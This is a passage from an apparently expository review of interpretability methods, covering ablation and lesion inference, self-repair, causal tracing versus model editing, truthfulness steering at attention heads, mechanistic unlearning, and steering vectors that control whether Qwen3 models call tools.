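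This happens because the units depend on input from one another. A name or picture activates some of the semantic units, which then excite or inhibit each other over ten cycles until the pattern settles. A living thing has about two functional units, which get much of their input from its sixteen visual units. When most of the visual units are gone, the functional units get too little input to reach their proper values. A nonliving thing has more functional units to support each other, so knowledge of it is less impaired. Damage to visual knowledge alone therefore looks like the loss of everything known about living things.

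It is debatable whether this violates locality. Plaut (1994) argued that it does not in a commentary titled *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption*. Each surviving functional unit keeps its connections to the other survivors and follows the same rule as before. Only its input, and therefore its activity, has changed. So the undamaged parts are still working as before if "working" refers to the rule they follow, but not if it refers to their activity. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997) complained in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?* that Farah's treatment was not rigorous enough to evaluate, and this ambiguity illustrates the difficulty.

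Interpreting an ablation experiment depends on the change in activity, because the experimenter observes the output of the whole damaged network, including the effects of every change the damage caused elsewhere.

### Opposite deficits from one reading network

Farah and McClelland's network had two labelled groups of semantic units, whereas the one Plaut examined in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) had no separable components. This network, which he had developed with Shallice, mapped a word's letters to its meaning and then to its pronunciation. The aim was to explain patients such as CAV, who could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, and PW, who could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones.

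One set of connections in the network leads from the letters towards the meaning. Another runs through "clean-up" units, which receive a rough version of the meaning and push it towards the nearest meaning the network has learned. The researchers gave concrete words more semantic features than abstract words, so the clean-up units could help more with concrete words. The network used both sets of connections for every word, but damage to the connections from the letters mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the clean-up connections mainly impaired concrete words.

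Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, accepts this result but thinks the dispute is partly about the word "module". The two sets of connections contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so damaging them unsurprisingly has different effects. That seems right, and it makes Plaut's result similar to Farah and McClelland's. A double dissociation can indicate that two parts of a network contribute differently to two tasks, even when neither part is dedicated to either task.

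In 1995, Bullinaria and Nick Chater tested whether a double dissociation could arise from damage with no particular location. They trained networks on regular items, which follow a common rule, and irregular items, which have to be learned one by one. When damaged, small networks sometimes lost the rule and kept the exceptions, and sometimes did the reverse. In larger networks, the double dissociations disappeared and the exceptions were always more fragile, because training on one regular item also strengthens the other regular items.

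The reason is easy to see in the input to a single output unit. This is a sum of contributions, one from each hidden unit, and the share that comes from hidden unit j is

Cⱼ = cⱼ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

where cⱼ is that unit's activity multiplied by the strength of its connection. If every share is far below 1, removing a few units at random hardly changes the sum. In a small network, some contributions are larger than the entire sum, with others of the opposite sign cancelling them. Removing one of these can reverse the output, so that the unit acts as a little module of its own. Bullinaria found many such contributions in a network with 30 hidden units and very few in one with 100. He estimates that avoiding the problem can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly requires.

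Bullinaria also reports that a large, fully distributed network can still produce a genuine double dissociation between common exceptions and rare regular items. Being common and being regular both protect an item, but how much each protects it depends on the kind of damage, so the original conclusion holds only when the two sets of items are matched in other respects. Researchers would need to match an agent's common and rare actions in a similar way before attributing a difference in fragility to separate mechanisms.

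Chance can also produce the appearance of two mechanisms. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and argued that they were the tails of a bell curve. Suppose random lesions impair two tasks equally on average, but the difference between the tasks varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Out of 1,000 lesions, about 23 will favour task A by more than 20 points, and about 23 will favour task B by more than 20. A researcher who selects one lesion from each tail would appear to have found a large double dissociation. Plaut raised a related concern about studies of single patients, because lesions of equal size in the same part of his network had different effects, and could even produce the opposite deficit.

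Contrasting deficits can arise without damage to two different places. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained one network to form English past tenses. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it learned 75% of regular verbs but only 22% of irregular ones. When they left the connections intact but often deleted the "-ed" ending from the training examples, it learned 38% of regular verbs and 97% of irregular ones, so the second deficit came from the training data. Both changes affected how the network learned, so the result is more relevant to comparing separately trained models than to ablating a trained one.

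### Two warnings from outside connectionism

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the lesion method to a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Nearly half of the transistors made no difference to any game, and nearly half were necessary for all three. Some of the remaining few hundred were necessary for only one game.

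Calling these "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading, because they carry out elementary operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need and the other two did not. The list of transistors that seem specific to one game also depends on which games were tested, since a fourth game might have needed some of the same ones. The lesion results were accurate. The error would be to describe a part by the task that failed when the part performs a much simpler operation. It is an open question how often researchers make the same mistake when they name attention heads after behaviours.

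An ability can also survive damage to a region that appears closely involved in it. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz and colleagues (2016) trained monkeys to judge the direction of motion in a grid of drifting striped patches. Activity in a region of the cortex called LIP closely tracked the decision as it formed and predicted the animal's choice. Activity in another region, MT, was much less closely related to the choice. But the monkeys judged the motion as well as before when the researchers temporarily silenced LIP with a drug, whereas silencing MT severely impaired their judgments.

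The drug had clearly reached LIP, because it changed where the monkeys looked in a different task that let them choose freely. So LIP carried decision signals that the monkeys did not need to judge the motion. Language model agents may be a similar case, since probes could read a coming action from states where interventions failed. The International Brain Laboratory (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded from more than 600,000 neurons in 139 mice and found activity related to choices and movements in a great many brain regions. Recordings cannot show which of those regions the mice needed.

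### Self-repair and unfamiliar states in language models

Language models give a clear example of Farah's problem. McGrath and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers in a model and found that a later layer often changed its output to make up for the loss. They named this the hydra effect, and researchers also call it self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it after ablating single attention heads in models of several families and sizes. The repair varied a good deal between prompts. It was usually incomplete but sometimes more than made up for the loss.

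In the earlier example of ten layers that each add 0.3 to a preference for left, ablating layer 4 lowers the total from 3.0 to 2.7 if the other layers keep their outputs. But suppose each of the six later layers responds by adding an extra 0.04. The total is then 2.94, so the measured effect is only 0.06, a fifth of what layer 4 contributed in the intact network. Plaut could say that locality still holds, because the later layers have the same weights. But their outputs have changed, and a researcher who reads 0.06 as layer 4's contribution makes the error that Farah described.

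Some self-repair requires no special mechanism. A transformer rescales the residual stream vector to a standard length before converting it into an output. Suppose the vector is (3, 4), where the first number supports the correct answer and the second is irrelevant. Its length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 leaves support of 0.6. If we ablate a head that contributed (1, 2.5), the remaining vector is (2, 1.5), with length 2.5, and the rescaled support is 0.8. Removing a head that supported the answer has made the answer more likely, because the head had supplied a larger share of the irrelevant component than of the support. Rushing and Nanda identified this rescaling as one source of self-repair, along with small groups of neurons that react to the missing information.

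Chater describes how compensation can create a double dissociation. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left hand but cannot write well, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but cannot reach the fruit. Uninjured people use their legs and right hand for both tasks, so the dissociation shows only which task has a substitute for the injured part. If a language model has a spare route for one decision but not for another, ablating a component that normally serves both will wrongly suggest that it serves only one.

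Ablation can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. The network has not learned what to do there, so its behaviour may reveal little about what the component usually does. The maze agent described earlier goes left when unit A is more active than unit B. Setting A to 0, a value it never normally takes, made it look like a "left unit". When A is instead set to its average value of 4, the agent makes the correct choice in four of the six cases, and fails only when it should go left far from the goal or right near it. This pattern suggests that A also carries distance, which zeroing hid.

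Even the average can produce a state that never occurs in the intact agent, such as (4, 1) when the agent is near the goal and should go left. Replacing a component's output with its output on another real input keeps that component within its usual range, but the combination of that output with the rest of the network's activity may still be new.

### Artificial aphasias

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest lesion studies of language models. Aphasias are language impairments that follow brain damage. The researchers damaged five models of about 1 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, one component in one layer at a time. They tested seven kinds of component, four in attention and three in the feed-forward blocks. Each time, they set a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the component's weights to zero, or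 all of them.

The damaged models then described scenes, answered questions about words and sentences, and repeated phrases. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each response for 21 symptoms, such as missing function words, invented words or getting stuck in a loop. This produced 112,426 scored responses from 2,528 lesions. The researchers scored 6,000 responses from people in the same way, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia.

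Damage to attention and to feed-forward blocks caused symptoms about equally often, in 56.8% and 59.4% of responses, but the kinds of symptom differed somewhat. Feed-forward damage led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, and attention damage led relatively more often to false starts and garbled word forms. This resembles a double dissociation, but it rests on averages over many lesions, which protects it from the bell-curve problem. The contrast appeared in all three model families and held when the researchers matched lesions for the total number of symptoms.

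The symptom profiles for attention and feed-forward damage were only a small distance apart, 3.73 percentage points over all the symptoms together, or less than one point for a typical symptom. When the damage was total, the distance rose to 8.05 points. This is good evidence that attention and feed-forward blocks are not interchangeable, but it gives little reason to assign either a particular linguistic function. Roll and colleagues do not assign one, and they describe a lesion profile as a controlled stress test rather than a component's normal function.

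The location of the damage had a larger effect. Lesions in the early layers did the most harm, and those beyond about 70% of the way through a model did almost none. A lesion to one late layer removes only what that layer adds. In Nagar and Tan's tic-tac-toe model, a patch at layer 25 of 28 still usually changed the move, because it replaced everything that had accumulated in the residual stream by then. The decision can therefore be fully present at a late layer that contributes hardly anything to it.

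In a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, ablating a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and ablating pairs of components had minimal effects. Symptoms appeared only when the researchers damaged several layers at once. With 25% damage, lesions to one feed-forward component caused repetition loops in 41% of responses, compared with 2% for one attention component. The single lesions may have caused no detectable symptoms because of self-repair or, more simply, because each layer of a larger model contributes a smaller share of the total. Roll and colleagues did not measure how the later layers responded, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

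Roll and colleagues found that the overall patterns of symptoms in damaged language models and people with aphasia were very different, which limits the analogy behind the method. The models got stuck in loops in 43.4% of responses and the people in 10.9%, while unclear meaning was about three times as common among the people. Human symptoms also tended to occur in clusters, which the models' symptoms mostly did not. Some lesions did resemble certain types of aphasia more than others, and earlier studies had reported that damaged models reproduce types of human aphasia.

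Roll and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on an automated scorer. Earlier work had validated it against human experts on 561 texts, and both a different scoring model and a simple rule-based scorer reproduced the broad contrast between attention and feed-forward damage. Always choosing the most probable next token may have encouraged repetition loops. They also note that zeroing weights can create unfamiliar states, and they found similar results when they replaced the weights with their average. This only partly answers the objection, because the replacement is still unlike anything that occurred in training. The study measures general language failures, so it could miss damage that leaves language intact but changes an agent's choice of action.

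### Checks for an ablation claim

Suppose a researcher ablates a few attention heads in a maze agent, and the agent stops going after a key it doesn't need. Before concluding that those heads produce the unwanted choice, the researcher should test whether the damaged agent still fetches a key when a door is locked, finds its way through a maze with no key, and writes coherent reasoning. If it now ignores every key, the heads may help it notice keys rather than decide to pick them up. No list of tasks is ever complete, as Jonas and Kording's transistors illustrate, so any claim that the heads are specific to one choice is relative to the tasks tested.

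The researcher should also vary the amount of damage, scaling the heads' output to 75%, 50% and 25% as well as removing them, and plot performance on each task. If trips to the useless key disappear after mild damage and trips to the useful key disappear only after severe damage, one mechanism could still serve both, with the useless trips simply being more fragile. A second lesion that impaired useful trips more, and useless trips less, than the first lesion did would be better evidence for separate mechanisms.

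Researchers can judge how unusual the result is by comparing it with the effects of random damage. They can draw, say, 100 random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers, ablate each set and record the effect on every task. The chosen heads should change the unwanted choice more than nearly all of the random sets do. Ideally, the random sets should also match the chosen heads in how much they normally add to the residual stream, because ablating heads with large outputs does more damage whatever their function. Researchers who found the heads by trying many candidates also have to confirm the effect on new mazes, because the heads may otherwise just come from the tail of Juola and Plunkett's bell curve.

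Compensation matters most when an ablation appears to do nothing. To detect it, researchers can repeat the ablation while holding all later components at their outputs from the intact run. If the model's choice changes only when those components are held fixed, they were compensating. Ablating components in pairs or larger groups can also reveal backup routes, as removing pairs of shared edges did in Chen and colleagues' names task.

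Finally, the researcher should compare zeroing the heads' outputs with replacing them with average values or with outputs from other real inputs. If only zeroing changes the agent's choice, the most likely explanation is that it put the network in a state the network had never learned to handle. If all three replacements change the choice and the other checks succeed, the heads are probably necessary for the unwanted choice in mazes like those tested. But they may only supply information that the choice requires, such as the position of the key, while other parts of the network make the choice.

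## Whether to intervene where the behaviour was located

Suppose the attention heads in that example pass every check, so the researcher has good reason to think that the agent's trips to the useless key depend on them. The natural next step is to intervene on those heads. Much applied interpretability research works this way. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) collects more than 200 papers and organizes the field around a pipeline in which researchers first find the components responsible for a behaviour and then modify them.

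This practice relies on two inferences. The first is that if a component produces a behaviour, it is the best place to change that behaviour. The second is that if modifying a component changes the behaviour as expected, that component must have been responsible for it. Researchers often present a successful edit as confirmation that they found the right component. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no standard way to determine whether the components a method finds are the best ones causally, and that many interventions depend on a single method of finding them.

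### Causal tracing as a guide to editing

Two leading methods for editing facts, ROME and MEMIT, change the weights of feed-forward blocks in early to middle layers. Their developers chose those layers using causal tracing results averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing also identifies the best layer to edit for an individual fact.

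Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, and it works as follows.

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its internal states. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the starting vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved outputs of the feed-forward blocks at one token position, in a few neighbouring layers.
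4. Calculate how much of the lost probability returns:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

Hase and colleagues restored five layers at a time and took each layer's highest score across token positions. If restoring layers 4 to 8 raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461/0.922, or 0.5.

They then used ROME to replace true facts with false ones, editing one layer at a time. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score, which compares the probability of the new, false answer before and after the edit:

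rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

They did this at nine of the 28 layers in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for 652 facts that the model already completed correctly. Finally, they calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could predict from the choice of layer, the tracing effect or both.

| Used to predict edit success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
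| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once we know which layer someone edited, the tracing effect barely helps predict whether the edit worked. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last. The choice of layer therefore probably predicts success mainly by separating the last layer from the rest. The high scores also left little variation for the tracing effect to explain. But when Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with paraphrased prompts, where success varied more within each layer, adding the tracing effect still explained only another 2.4 percentage points of the variation, so its low predictive value doesn't seem to be just a consequence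 of nearly every edit succeeding.

Tracing also did little to predict how well edits would erase or strengthen a fact rather than replace it. Hase and colleagues tested both, along with two other variants and three more editing methods, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points to the prediction of an edit's success. It helped most in a rather artificial task, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite the kind of noise in the subject that tracing itself uses. Even for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing added only 0.2 points to the prediction of ROME's success. They reached the same conclusion with a larger version of GPT-2, a second dataset and a localization method based on ablation.

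### Why a correct location can be a poor guide

Suppose layers 5 to 8 each add 1 to the model's preference for "Seattle" over "Paris", and the other layers add nothing. Noise removes this total preference of 4, and restoring the four layers brings it back, so tracing correctly identifies where the information came from. Now suppose we edit layer 12 so that it adds −8 whenever the prompt is about the Space Needle. The total becomes −4 and the model answers "Paris", although layer 12 contributed nothing to the original answer. The edit only requires layer 12 to detect the subject and write a large enough change that later layers don't undo.

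Hase and colleagues propose a similar explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this somewhat puzzling, because rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it should matter where information enters the residual stream. They leave the question open.

Hase and colleagues' negative result is only about the choice of layer, so tracing may still help with other choices, such as which token to target. Tracing had pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better on average when it targets that token than when it targets others. Hase and colleagues caution that a test on individual facts would be stronger evidence.

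This is partly encouraging for distributed decisions, because an edit might override the other layers' contributions even at a layer where the result has not yet accumulated. The failed single-layer patches in Arghal and colleagues' mazes don't rule this out, because patching does not search for the most effective change. But facts are an easier case than maze decisions. Hase and colleagues used short prompts with brief answers, and they warn that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. A maze agent can return to the maze description and its own reasoning many times before it moves.

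### Truthfulness at random attention heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined whether successfully changing a behaviour by editing part of a model shows that the behaviour is located there. They chose a case in which the evidence looked strong. An earlier method, inference-time intervention (ITI), had made language models more truthful by steering a small number of attention heads. Wang and Veitch repeated it with Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads across 32 layers.

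ITI trains a probe on each head's output to distinguish truthful from false answers to TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Wang and Veitch kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. At each one, they added a steering vector pointing from the average output for false answers to the average output for truthful ones. Automated judges then scored the model's new answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The main measure was the product of the two scores, because noncommittal answers can score well on truthfulness alone.

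For comparison, they steered 16 random sets of 16 heads in the same way. Steering the heads chosen by probes worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), while steering many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Many researchers would take this comparison with random heads as good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

But the probes and the steering vectors came from the same internal states, which favours the chosen heads. If a head's outputs for truthful and false answers hardly differ, its probe will be inaccurate, and its steering vector, the difference between the two averages, will be mostly noise. Steering that head will fail even if some other vector would have worked. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of choosing the right heads from the effect of having better vectors for them.

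To separate the two, Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained the edit on pairs of answers to the same question x, one truthful (y⁺) and one false (y⁻), to bring the following quantity close to a fixed target:

log [ (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) / (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] ≈ 1/(2τ)

Here π is the edited model's probability for an answer and π₀ is the original model's. If τ is 0.1, one of the values tested, the target is 5. The edit should then multiply the ratio of the truthful answer's probability to the false one's by e⁵, or about 148. Because the target is finite, the training objective doesn't favour increasing the ratio indefinitely at the expense of everything else.

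In each layer, the edit adds the vector (a · o)Wb to the residual stream, where o contains the outputs of all the layer's heads and W is the matrix that writes them into the stream. Training finds b, the change to the heads' outputs, and a, which determines how strongly to apply that change to a given input. To confine the edit to certain heads, Wang and Veitch set b to zero for all the others.

| Heads edited | Simple steering vectors | Optimized edits |
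|---|---|---|
| 16 with the best probes | Clear improvement | About as good as editing all heads |
| 16 at random | Often no noticeable effect | Often about as good as editing all heads |
| 1 at random | Not tested | 5 of 24 heads matched editing all heads |

With optimized edits, the random sets of heads that had looked useless were often as effective as the chosen heads. Because 16 heads might give an optimizer enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits worked as well as an optimized edit to the attention output of every layer, though none of the five heads had an accurate probe.

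A head can carry no information about truthfulness and still be a good place to control it. If the head's average output is the same for truthful and false answers, the simple steering vector is zero, and increasing its strength changes nothing. But the head still writes to the residual stream, so training can find a change to its output that leads later layers to produce more truthful answers.

The single-head edits were also less local than they sound. As Wang and Veitch describe the procedure, they restricted b to the chosen head but not a, so the strength of the edit could depend on information from all 32 heads in the layer. This makes it less surprising that editing one head was enough. It still doesn't support using probes to choose heads, because the edits to random heads had the same advantage.

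Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits alone cannot show where a behaviour is located, and their experiment supports this well. They also make the stronger suggestion that truthfulness does not appear to be localizable. But an optimizer's ability to produce a behaviour by editing many different places is little evidence about which of them the unedited model relies on. Alpaca may ordinarily use the 16 chosen heads to answer truthfully, and many other heads may be able to override them. Ablation and patching could test this, with the precautions already described.

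Even with optimized edits, the chosen heads did better than random heads in one respect, improving multiple-choice scores slightly more. These scores depend on the probabilities that the model gives to prewritten answers, which it might never produce itself. Wang and Veitch suggest that the heads could be special for what the model "knows" and not for what it generates, but they don't consider their results rigorous evidence of this.

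Of the 24 single heads, five matched full tuning and 19 fell short, but probe accuracy did not identify the five. A change at an unrelated head can alter how truthful the model is, so someone who monitors only the 16 chosen heads may miss it.

### Cases in which choosing the site helped

Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *REAL* that simple probes choose the wrong heads and that a better method makes steering much more effective. For each head, they train a small network to compress the head's output into a short sequence of codes that separate truthful from untruthful answers. They rank the heads by how well these codes distinguish the two kinds of answer on new examples, and steer the highest-ranked heads most strongly.

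With ITI's simple steering vectors, this improved TruthfulQA multiple-choice scores by an average of 20% relative to ITI's own choice of heads. The largest gain was 81.5%, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose accuracy rose from 24.5% to 44.4%. But the model had scored 40.2% without steering, so most of that gain came from avoiding the drop in accuracy that ITI had caused.

The advantage was much smaller with trained steering vectors. Zhan and colleagues combined their choice of heads with LoFiT, which trains its vectors and normally selects its own heads. Multiple-choice scores rose by only 2–4% in relative terms, for example from 59.6% to 60.9% in Llama2-7B-Chat. This is roughly what we would expect from Wang and Veitch's result, because a good optimizer can compensate for a poor choice of heads.

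Results on free-form answers are harder to reconcile with that explanation. When a language model judged Llama2-7B-Chat's answers, the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness was 12.7% with LoFiT's own heads and 21.4% with the heads chosen by REAL. Simple vectors at REAL's heads also reached 21.4%, which suggests that the choice of heads mattered more than how the researchers obtained the vectors. But this was only one model, and the main experiments compare REAL with other selection methods, not with random heads, so we can't tell whether REAL found unusually good heads or LoFiT had chosen unusually bad ones.

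Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, provide better evidence that location can matter. They wanted to make models forget or replace facts in a way that was difficult to reverse. They distinguish the parts of a model that look up a fact from the parts that extract it into an answer. When a prompt mentions an athlete, early feed-forward layers add information about the athlete's sport to the residual stream, and later components turn this into an answer such as "basketball". Methods that trace effects on the output often pick the later components. Editing those may block one route to the answer but leave the fact available through other routes.

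Guo and colleagues located the lookup layers for sports facts by using probes to find where an athlete's sport rapidly became easier to read. In Gemma-7B, these were layers 2 to 7. They then trained only the feed-forward weights in those layers, and repeated the training with the same number of parameters at sites chosen by causal tracing or at random. The table shows how often a model still identified the correct sport after being trained to forget basketball players. The multiple-choice questions had four options, so guessing would give 25%.

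| Weights trained | Original question format | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Sites from causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Random sites | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All feed-forward blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

Training the lookup layers worked far better than training the sites from causal tracing, but only modestly better than training the whole model. Training random sites appears to work very badly, but the resulting models still produced the facts even in the original format, which suggests that the training itself had failed. Guo and colleagues report that the best learning rate depended strongly on the site. They tuned it separately for the lookup layers, causal tracing and the whole model, but used rates borrowed from these for the random sites.

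They also tested whether the models could recover the forgotten information. After editing each model to change the sports of selected athletes, they retrained it on the correct sports for half of those athletes and tested it on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits at sites from causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. They also recovered much less after edits at random sites than after edits at the causal tracing sites, and in an appendix the researchers describe both random sites and whole-model training as "competitive" with the lookup layers. The recovery test therefore mainly shows that the causal tracing sites were a poor choice.

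The multiple-choice results are stronger evidence for choosing the lookup layers. Editing these layers worked better on such questions than editing any other site, including random feed-forward layers trained with the same learning rate. All the sites had done about equally well at replacing facts in the original format. Like Hase and colleagues' high rewrite scores, this suggests that many sites can be edited to change a particular answer, but that fewer produce a change that carries over to questions in another form. An operator who wants an agent to stop going after useless keys needs a change that carries over, since the agent will encounter mazes not used in training.

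### How to choose a site

Guo and colleagues had to understand what different parts of the model do, which takes much more work than running a standard search. Researchers may also have to change a model before they have that understanding. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing focus on fully explaining the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the previous year, the team had given more priority to work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, so the team still looks inside models. The change in priorities is a reason not to make every intervention wait for a complete mechanism, though it isn't evidence about which sites are best to edit.

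It takes less work to treat the place where the behaviour was located as one candidate site, and to choose where to intervene based on the results of interventions. For the maze agent, the steps would be as follows.

1. Set aside mazes for the final test. They should include mazes with useful keys, mazes with useless keys and mazes described in a different format.
2. Sweep across layers, components, token positions and strengths. The positions should include the description of the key, the end of the prompt, the reasoning and the tokens just before the action. Include the site that patching or ablation suggested.
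3. Optimize the intervention separately at each promising site. Use the same training examples and the same number of adjustable values, and tune the learning rate for each site.
4. Do the same at random sites of equal number and kind. Also train an intervention on the whole model, to see how much the restriction to one site costs.
5. Choose the site that best stops the unwanted trips while preserving the useful ones, and test it once on the mazes set aside at the start.

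Testing on new mazes matters even more here than for an ablation, because a sweep tries so many settings. Sweeping 24 layers, four positions and five strengths means trying 480 settings. If none had any effect, and chance made the measured results vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best of 480 independent settings would still appear to help by about 9 points.

Comparing the suggested site with more random sites gives stronger evidence. If the suggested site is no better than the others, it has a 1 in 21 chance of beating all 20 random sites. With only two or three random sites, that chance rises to 1 in 3 or 1 in 4, so beating them is very weak evidence.

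If the suggested site beats nearly all the optimized random sites on new mazes, the researcher can claim that localization was a useful guide for this particular change. If random sites do as well, the researcher can still use whichever intervention works best, but can claim only that it controls the choice from that site. Neither result shows where the unedited agent makes its decision. If every site fails, this kind of intervention did not work with this amount of training, but a different kind, or intervening at several sites at once, might still succeed.

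## Steering the choice to call a tool

An agent that can search the web, run code or send an email has to decide at every turn whether to use a tool or answer directly. In several open-weight models, the first token shows which it chose, because tool calls begin with a special marker and direct answers begin with an ordinary word. This makes the decision easier to study than a move in a maze. It has also proved easier to steer, even with simple steering vectors computed without optimization.

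### How to build and test a steering vector

The usual recipe takes a difference of means. Researchers collect N pairs of inputs, one that produces the wanted behaviour (+) and one that does not (−). They run the model on both, record the residual stream h at one layer and position, and average the differences:

v = (1/N) × [(h₁⁺ − h₁⁻) + (h₂⁺ − h₂⁻) + … + (hₙ⁺ − hₙ⁻)]

When the model later runs on a new input, they replace the state h at that layer with

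h + αv

where α is the strength, and a negative α pushes the behaviour the other way. Averaging cancels whatever varies at random between the two sides of a pair, but it keeps every consistent difference. If all the tool-calling prompts were about code and all the others about history, v would also contain the difference between code and history.

The method leaves four choices open. The first is the token position. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two common versions. Activation addition uses a single pair and adds the vector at one position, while contrastive activation addition averages many pairs at the last token and adds the vector at every position the model generates.

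To choose a layer, researchers can start by measuring how well v separates the two sides, which takes little compute. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes one such measure, d′. To calculate it, researchers project the recorded states onto the line along v, then divide the distance between the two sides' averages by the typical spread within each side. But a high d′, like an accurate probe, shows only that the states differ. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore selects the layer by how much steering there changes behaviour on validation examples.

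The same α can change the residual stream vector by very different proportions at different sites, because the vector's length varies with depth and between models. Adding a vector of length 10 changes a state of length 50 by 20%, but a state of length 500 by only 2%. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses strength as a fraction of the current state's length.

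Finally, the matched random control adds a random vector of the same length as αv at the same layer and position. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such a vector is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to v, so it barely moves the state along v. Ideally, the control uses many such vectors.

### One verb decides whether Qwen3-8B calls a tool

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts that differ in one word. Each prompt gave Qwen3-8B a tool for writing files, instructions for formatting a call, and a programming task. One version asked for the function with a verb such as "write", "build" or "save". The other asked the model to "discuss", "review" or "study" the function. They turned off the model's reasoning, so its first token showed whether it was calling the tool. They kept 500 pairs in which the first verb led to a call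 and the second did not, using 300 to build the vector and 200 to test it.

They first used activation patching to find the site. In the early layers, the information that determined the tool call was at the verb. By layer 24 of 36, it had reached the last position of the prompt, and replacing that one state with the one from the "write" prompt made the model call the tool on every held-out "discuss" prompt. They then averaged the differences at that site to get the vector and applied it at full strength (α = 1).

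| Intervention on held-out prompts | Calls before | Calls after | Marker's score before | Marker's score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the vector to "discuss" prompts | 0% | 100% | 25.11 | 32.50 |
| Subtract it from "write" prompts | 100% | 0% | 32.28 | 24.80 |

The score in the last two columns is the model's raw score for the call marker, before conversion to a probability. This score normally differs by 7.17 between the two kinds of prompt. Adding the vector raised it by 7.39 and subtracting the vector lowered it by 7.48, both slightly more than the normal gap. The selection of pairs guaranteed the 0% and 100% in the "before" column, but not the results after steering.

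Gong and colleagues repeated the procedure in neighbouring layers, using a separate set of prompts. At layer 22, adding the vector produced calls on 82.0% of "discuss" prompts, and subtracting it left calls on 45.7% of "write" prompts. Layer 24 was the earliest tested layer where both directions worked completely. The random control at layer 24 produced calls on 18.7% of "discuss" prompts, compared with at most 0.3% in the three other layers. The learned vector was still far more effective, but this result is a good reason to test more than one random vector.

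The vector mostly represented a reason not to call the tool. With a neutral verb such as "handle", the model gave the call marker an average probability of 0.85, and an analysis verb reduced this to 0.004. The instructions on how to format a call produced most of the model's default tendency to call. When the researchers removed everything else before the request, the model almost always called the tool, even when asked to discuss the code. Verbs such as "discuss" counteract this default, and adding the vector largely cancels their effect.

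Whether a request leads the model to call a tool depends on which tool is available. The model called the file-writing tool on only 4% of requests to "review" code. When the researchers replaced it with a tool for submitting reviews, the model called that tool on all of them. The vector therefore probably does not just encode which verb appeared.

### Many components, one state

The vector acts on one state, but the computation that produces that state is widely distributed. Gong and colleagues ran two circuit searches. The first looked for a small core of components. They tested each core by inserting its outputs from the "write" run into the "discuss" run and measuring how much of the difference between the two runs this restored. They also did the reverse, inserting the core's "discuss" outputs into the "write" run.

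| Model | Components in the core | Recovered by the core | Recovered by random sets of equal size | Lost when the core is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18 | 0.989 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18 | 0.998 | 0.871 | 0.832 |
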